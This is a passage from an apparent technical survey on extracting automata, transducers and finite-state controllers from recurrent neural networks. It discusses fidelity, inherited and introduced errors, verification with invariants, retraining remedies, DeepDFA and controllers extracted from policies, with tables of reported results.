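Without labels or rules, one can measure only the agreement between A and N. *PrefixGuard* (2026) compares small DFAs with a GRU that warns when an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task step by step, is likely to fail. The DFAs gave between 71% and 98% of the GRU's warnings. On three of the four sets of tasks, between 64% and 88% of the DFAs' own warnings matched one from the GRU. On the fourth, only 37% to 76% did, which *PrefixGuard* attributes to a shortage of test data. If warnings are rare, these two measures are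 more informative than fidelity, because a model that never warns would agree with the GRU most of the time.

Measuring agreement between A and N cannot reveal inherited errors, because the two models give the same answer on all of them. Training more networks from different random starting weights can reveal some, because when two networks disagree on a string, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. But if the training strings fit "does not end in 000" as well as "no 000", all of the networks may learn the wrong rule. They will then agree with one another and with every faithful automaton.

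## What should be done once the fault is found?

How to handle an automaton's errors depends on its purpose. In the ten-thousand-string example of the previous section, the automaton inherited 350 errors, introduced 150 and repaired 50. Someone auditing the network is looking for the 350 inherited errors, and the 50 repairs are defects because they hide faults in the network. Someone replacing the network with the automaton wants to remove all 500 errors and keep the repairs. The 150 introduced errors are bad for both purposes, so they should be fixed first.

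The grammar 6 network of Slimi and colleagues is a small example of the difference. The automaton extracted from it is probably correct, which would make it a better classifier than the network, but an auditor who looked only at the automaton would conclude that the network makes no mistakes.

Someone who wants to use the automaton in place of the network can also correct the automaton by hand. In the made-up "no 000" example from the first section, redirecting the one wrong arrow makes the automaton correct on every string, without any retraining. Ginn and colleagues suggest small edits like this for their transducers. Such edits may be hard to make, since the transducer extracted for Cebuano has 280 states, while the expert's equally accurate one has 30. Editing the automaton doesn't help an auditor, because it doesn't change the network.

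### When a proof about the automaton holds for the network

One reason to extract an automaton is to prove something about it, but the proof may not hold for the network. Take the one-neuron network for "only 1s" with w = 3, which accepts the empty string, 1, 11 and 111 and rejects everything else. The grid method extracted the correct two-state automaton from it. Two properties are easy to prove of that automaton:

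- It never accepts a string that contains a 0.
- It accepts every string of 1s.

The first property also holds for the network, but the second fails at 1111 even though fidelity is high. The two models disagree on only one of the 1,024 strings of ten symbols, so fidelity at that length is 99.9%.

The first proof, that the automaton never accepts a forbidden string, also holds for the network because the automaton accepts every string that the network accepts. The second proof would carry over only if the network accepted every string that the automaton accepts. Neither proof requires full equivalence, but each requires one of these conditions to hold for every string, and no finite random test can establish that.

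A test can establish a weaker result. If the automaton never accepts a forbidden string, then every forbidden string that the network accepts is one on which the two disagree. Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this to prove that

P(N accepts a forbidden string) ≤ P(N accepts and A rejects) ≤ d

Here d is again the disagreement rate. In their experiments, they aimed to show with 99.95% confidence that the middle term was below 0.05%. Their formula requires about 16,600 random strings without such a disagreement at the first check, and each later check requires about 1,400 more than the one before, because repeated checks give a bad automaton more chances to pass by luck. Even then, a million strings drawn the same way could include up to 500 violations.

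The alternative is to prove the property on the network itself. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, do this with invariants, statements about the hidden state that are true at the start and remain true after every update. A simple invariant for the one-neuron network with w = 8 is "the value is at least 0.9". The neuron starts at 0.95, and a 1 moves 0.9 to 0.95 and any higher value to above 0.95. The network therefore accepts strings of 1s of any length. With w = 3 the same proof correctly fails, because a 1 moves 0.9 down to 0.73.

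An invariant reduces a question about a whole sequence to one about a single update, which tools for non-recurrent networks can check. Jacoby and colleagues report that their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. However, finding a useful invariant is much harder for hundreds of hidden units than for one. Khmelnitsky and colleagues also note that the method verifies a property only within a set time interval.

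### Finding errors without finishing the extraction

An auditor who wants examples of errors may not need a faithful automaton. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks on random languages and checked them against 138 rules, with a limit of ten minutes per check. They compared random testing, checking the automaton after extraction finishes, and their own method, which checks every automaton that L* proposes during extraction.

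| Method | Checks that found an error | Average time | Average length of the error | Average queries to the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 symbols | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 symbols | 3,701,916 |
| Checking during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 symbols | 28,318 |

Full extraction found the fewest errors, probably because L* spent most of the time limit refining the automaton. Its final automata had 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the method that checks along the way. Random testing found the most errors, but it is hard to tell what caused a mistake on a string of 111 symbols.

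Short errors can also lead to families of errors. One network wrongly accepted "abcee", and in the extracted automaton "abce" formed a loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the loop up to 100 times before the final "e", and the network wrongly accepted all 100 strings. They found such a family for 81 of the 109 errors.

### Retraining the network

If training is at fault, the remedy depends on the cause. A network that is too small needs more units, one that settled on poor weights needs retraining from new random weights, and one that learned the wrong rule needs training examples that contradict that rule. In Omlin and Giles's experiments, raising the number of training strings from 50 to 1,000 reduced the networks' error on 1,000-symbol strings from 60% to under 5%.

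Longer examples can be more informative than additional short ones. A network that learned "does not end in 000" instead of "no 000" is wrong more often on longer strings, so longer examples contradict its rule more often. Correcting drift also requires long examples. The neuron with w = 5 fails only after 24 steps, so training on shorter strings produces no error to correct.

But long strings are harder to learn from. With w = 3, each update shrinks any change in the neuron's value to at most three-quarters of its size. After 20 updates, at most 0.3% of the change is left, so an error at the end of the string gives gradient descent almost no information about the beginning. Scoring the answer after every symbol, which helped small networks in the third section, partly avoids this.

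Strings that the network is found to misclassify during extraction can be added to the training set with the correct labels. A single string may not be enough, since a large network can memorize it as an exception. Adding many related strings, such as repetitions of "abce", makes memorizing harder, although Khmelnitsky and colleagues did not retrain their networks to test this.

Some evidence for targeted additions comes from a different setting, in which a recurrent network controls an agent instead of classifying strings. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained networks to handle many variants of the same task. After each round of training, they extracted a finite-state controller, searched for the variant on which it performed worst, and added that variant to the training set. On a drone task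 with 3,200 variants, this gave more stable training and much better controllers than adding variants at random.

Training can also push the hidden states towards discrete values, which may reduce both drift and grouping errors. Adding noise to the activation function had this effect in Oliva and Lago-Fernández's experiments, and continuing to train after the network reaches a perfect score may also help. Two recent methods go further and design the training around the automaton to be extracted.

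### Training a network to become a transducer

Ginn and colleagues start from pairs of words, such as "run" with tags for the third person singular, and "runs". Their method has five steps:

1. Match each input symbol with the piece of output it should produce, using a statistical algorithm that prefers matches common in the whole data set.
2. Train a simple recurrent network to predict the output piece for each symbol from the current hidden state and that symbol. The network therefore gets feedback at every step instead of once per word.
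3. During training, penalize weights that can stretch differences between hidden vectors.
4. Run the network on the training words and on artificial ones, and cluster the hidden states with k-means.
5. Build the arrows from the most common transitions, splitting clusters where frequent transitions conflict.

The artificial words matter because a transducer produces no output when it has no arrow for the next symbol, whereas a network always produces some. For inflection, Ginn and colleagues made these words by combining known words with tags from other words. For the other tasks, they generated plausible letter sequences of up to six symbols.

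The penalty in step 3 has a trade-off. If the recurrent weights shrink every difference, two hidden vectors move closer together with each symbol, which prevents small disturbances from growing but also erases old information. The neuron with w = 3 loses its bit in this way. Ginn and colleagues gave the penalty a modest weight and report that it made extraction more robust, but they did not vary the penalty in their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time.

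The next table shows their test results averaged over languages. OSTIA is a standard algorithm that builds a transducer from word pairs, without a network. Some of its runs reached a one-day limit before they finished merging states.

| Task | Languages | Extracted transducer | OSTIA | Data-driven OSTIA | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% | 16% | 17% | 90% |
| Spelling to pronunciation | 15 | 33% | 6% | 9% | – |
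| Old spelling to modern | 7 | 51% | 44% | 43% | – |

The extracted transducers beat both versions of OSTIA on every pronunciation data set and every inflection data set except Swahili, but on only four of the seven sets of old spellings. Some individual scores are imprecise. For example, the 93.8% for Tajik, which equals the expert's score, comes from only 16 test words.

It is less clear which change produced the gains. On four data sets, Ginn and colleagues replaced the training task in step 2 with ordinary yes-or-no classification. Accuracy fell by up to nine percentage points on two of them and rose by about one point on the other two. They conclude that the method does not depend much on the training task, although they had expected it to. The largest effect in these tests came from step 1, where a simpler way of matching symbols reduced accuracy on Georgian pronunciation from 59.6%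 to 40.7%.

Ginn and colleagues do not report the networks' accuracy, so readers cannot tell which of the transducers' errors came from the networks and which from the extraction. At least one kind must come from the networks. The letter c sounds different in "cat" and "cent", but the network has to output the sound before it reads the next letter, so no weights could get both words right. Neither longer training nor better clustering would fix this. Ginn and colleagues propose outputting nothing for the c and then producing the sounds for both letters after reading the next one, or using a network that reads in both directions.

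### DeepDFA and noisy labels

In DeepDFA, the 2024 method of Umili and Capobianco from the second section, the network itself becomes a DFA. Its hidden state h(t) is a list of probabilities, one for each automaton state, and each input symbol x has its own table T[x] of transition probabilities:

h(t) = h(t−1) T[x(t)]

T = softmax(θ / τ)

Here θ stands for the learned scores, softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities, and τ is a "temperature". If two possible next states have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at τ = 1, 98% at τ = 0.5, and almost 100% at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature during training therefore gradually turns a probabilistic automaton into a deterministic one. Starting at a low temperature can prevent the network from learning.

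With the published settings, the temperature starts at 1 and falls by 0.1% per training pass, so it is still about 0.82 after the maximum of 200 passes. Umili and Capobianco then read off the DFA at a temperature of 0.00001, which amounts to rounding. This is a small extraction step that could introduce errors, but they report that the rounded and unrounded versions have the same accuracy once the temperature is around 0.8. When both versions score 100%, they must agree on every test string.

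On the seven Tomita grammars, DeepDFA always found a perfectly accurate automaton with the right number of states. L* extraction from ordinary networks did the same except on grammar 6, where it averaged 91.1% accuracy and 170.6 states over five runs. The published standard deviations are consistent with four runs that produced a correct three-state automaton and one that produced an automaton with about 841 states and 55% accuracy.

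Umili and Capobianco then flipped 1% of the training labels. DeepDFA still recovered all seven grammars, while an exact method that searches for the smallest DFA consistent with every label ran out of memory on five of them. On grammar 5, DeepDFA reached 100% accuracy with up to 15% of the labels wrong. Many training strings end in the same automaton state, so the correct labels for that state probably outweigh the wrong ones. Fitting each wrong label separately would also take many extra states.

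The results on random languages with 1% wrong labels were more mixed:

| States in the random DFA | Symbols | DeepDFA accuracy | DeepDFA states | L* accuracy | L* states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 93.6% | 11.5 | 98.4% | 131.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 95.1% | 37.2 | 92.0% | 290.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 99.6% | 14.7 | 98.9% | 359.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 96.0% | 34.9 | 66.2% | 420.3 |
| 30 | 2 | 99.6% | 22.6 | 98.2% | 238.9 |
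| 30 | 3 | 98.7% | 55.1 | 60.4% | 338.7 |

L* scored only 69.5% and 61.7% on the larger three-symbol languages even with correct labels, so the wrong labels do not explain its low scores there. DeepDFA scored 99.9% or more on every row with correct labels. Comparing those scores with its scores on noisy labels exaggerates the effect of noise, because Umili and Capobianco averaged the best five of ten runs for correct labels and all ten runs for noisy ones.

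DeepDFA can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, but the limit still applies, because it compares the automaton with the network. In DeepDFA the two are the same model apart from the final rounding, so all remaining error comes from training. That error was 6.4% in the first row of the table, and L* extraction from an ordinary network did better, so removing the extraction step does not guarantee a more accurate automaton. The limit also applies to the transducer method, which tries to reduce the network's errors and the introduced errors together but still has an extraction step that can add new errors.

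Both methods train a new network, so they are useful for replacement but cannot audit a network that is already in use. (A 2026 system by Umili and Capobianco with Francesco Argenziano is also called DeepDFA, but works in the opposite direction. It builds an automaton that the user already knows into a larger network as fixed weights.)

### Changing the extraction

If the network is right and the automaton is wrong, the symptoms often suggest which setting to change.

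| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Too few states, with errors on short strings | One group holds hidden states that behave differently | More intervals or clusters, or a split wherever transitions conflict |
| Different samples of strings give different automata | Some transitions are rare in the samples | More strings that pass through those transitions |
| No output for some inputs | The sample never used the necessary arrow | Artificial strings that cover more combinations |
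| L* stops early and fidelity is low | The equivalence check missed a disagreement | A finer initial split, and test strings that resemble real inputs |
| L* runs out of time with hundreds of states, though the network is right on realistic strings | L* is fitting erratic answers on unrealistic strings | For replacement, an earlier proposal that does well on labeled strings; for an audit, more time |

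The splitting method of Ginn and colleagues would correct the "no 000" error from the fourth section, where q1 and q2 shared a cluster. Suppose the network reads a 0 from that cluster 300 times, staying in the cluster 200 times and moving to the rejecting state 100 times. A majority vote discards the 100 moves to the rejecting state. With a threshold of 50, the splitting method counts both transitions and trains a simple classifier to separate the two sets of hidden vectors. The vectors from which the network stayed in the cluster belong to q1 and the others to q2, so the split restores the missing state. More data helps the splitting method, though it made no difference under a majority vote.

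The right grid size can also depend on what the automaton is for. A coarse grid that hides drift makes the automaton a better replacement for the network but less useful for auditing it. An auditor who suspects drift should use a finer grid and follow the hidden state through long strings, even if the resulting automaton is larger and less accurate.

### Finite-state controllers from recurrent policies

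Hudák and colleagues extract automata to replace the network. Their networks are policies, which choose an agent's next action from the incomplete observations it has made so far. The extracted controller has a few memory nodes. For each node and observation, it gives probabilities for the next action and the next node. A verification tool with a complete model of the task can calculate exactly how well the controller performs. Hudák and colleagues could only estimate the network's performance, using 512 simulated runs.

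They used two extraction methods. Alergia builds a tree from recorded runs and merges nodes with statistically similar futures. SIG trains a second network, whose memory is restricted to a chosen number of nodes, to imitate the first. The table gives averages over ten training runs and the result of SAYNT, a planning program that uses no neural network. Higher values are better, and the last three rows give probabilities of reaching a goal.

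| Task | Network (simulated) | Alergia controller | SIG controller | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

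The SIG controllers had only three memory nodes, yet they performed at most 5% worse than the networks. The Alergia controllers performed up to 10% worse. On average, no controller did better than its network. These figures don't measure how closely each controller reproduces its network's behavior.

In the table, the SIG controller for rocks-16 is close to the network, but both are far behind SAYNT, so better training would help more than better extraction. On a harder task, in which one controller had to handle 7,056 variants, the controller fell further behind the network as the network improved. Hudák and colleagues trained the same imitating network without restricting it to discrete memory nodes, and it matched the original network, so they concluded that the limited memory caused the gap. More nodes might reduce the gap, but larger controllers take longer to verify, in the worst case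 six times as long with Alergia as with SIG.

The calculated performance applies only if the controller, not the network, chooses the actions. On the drone task, the network reached the goal in about 61% of simulated runs, while the controllers have a calculated 58% probability of reaching it. Someone who needs a guarantee would therefore accept a success rate about three percentage points lower, and the guarantee would be reliable only to the extent that the model of the task is accurate.
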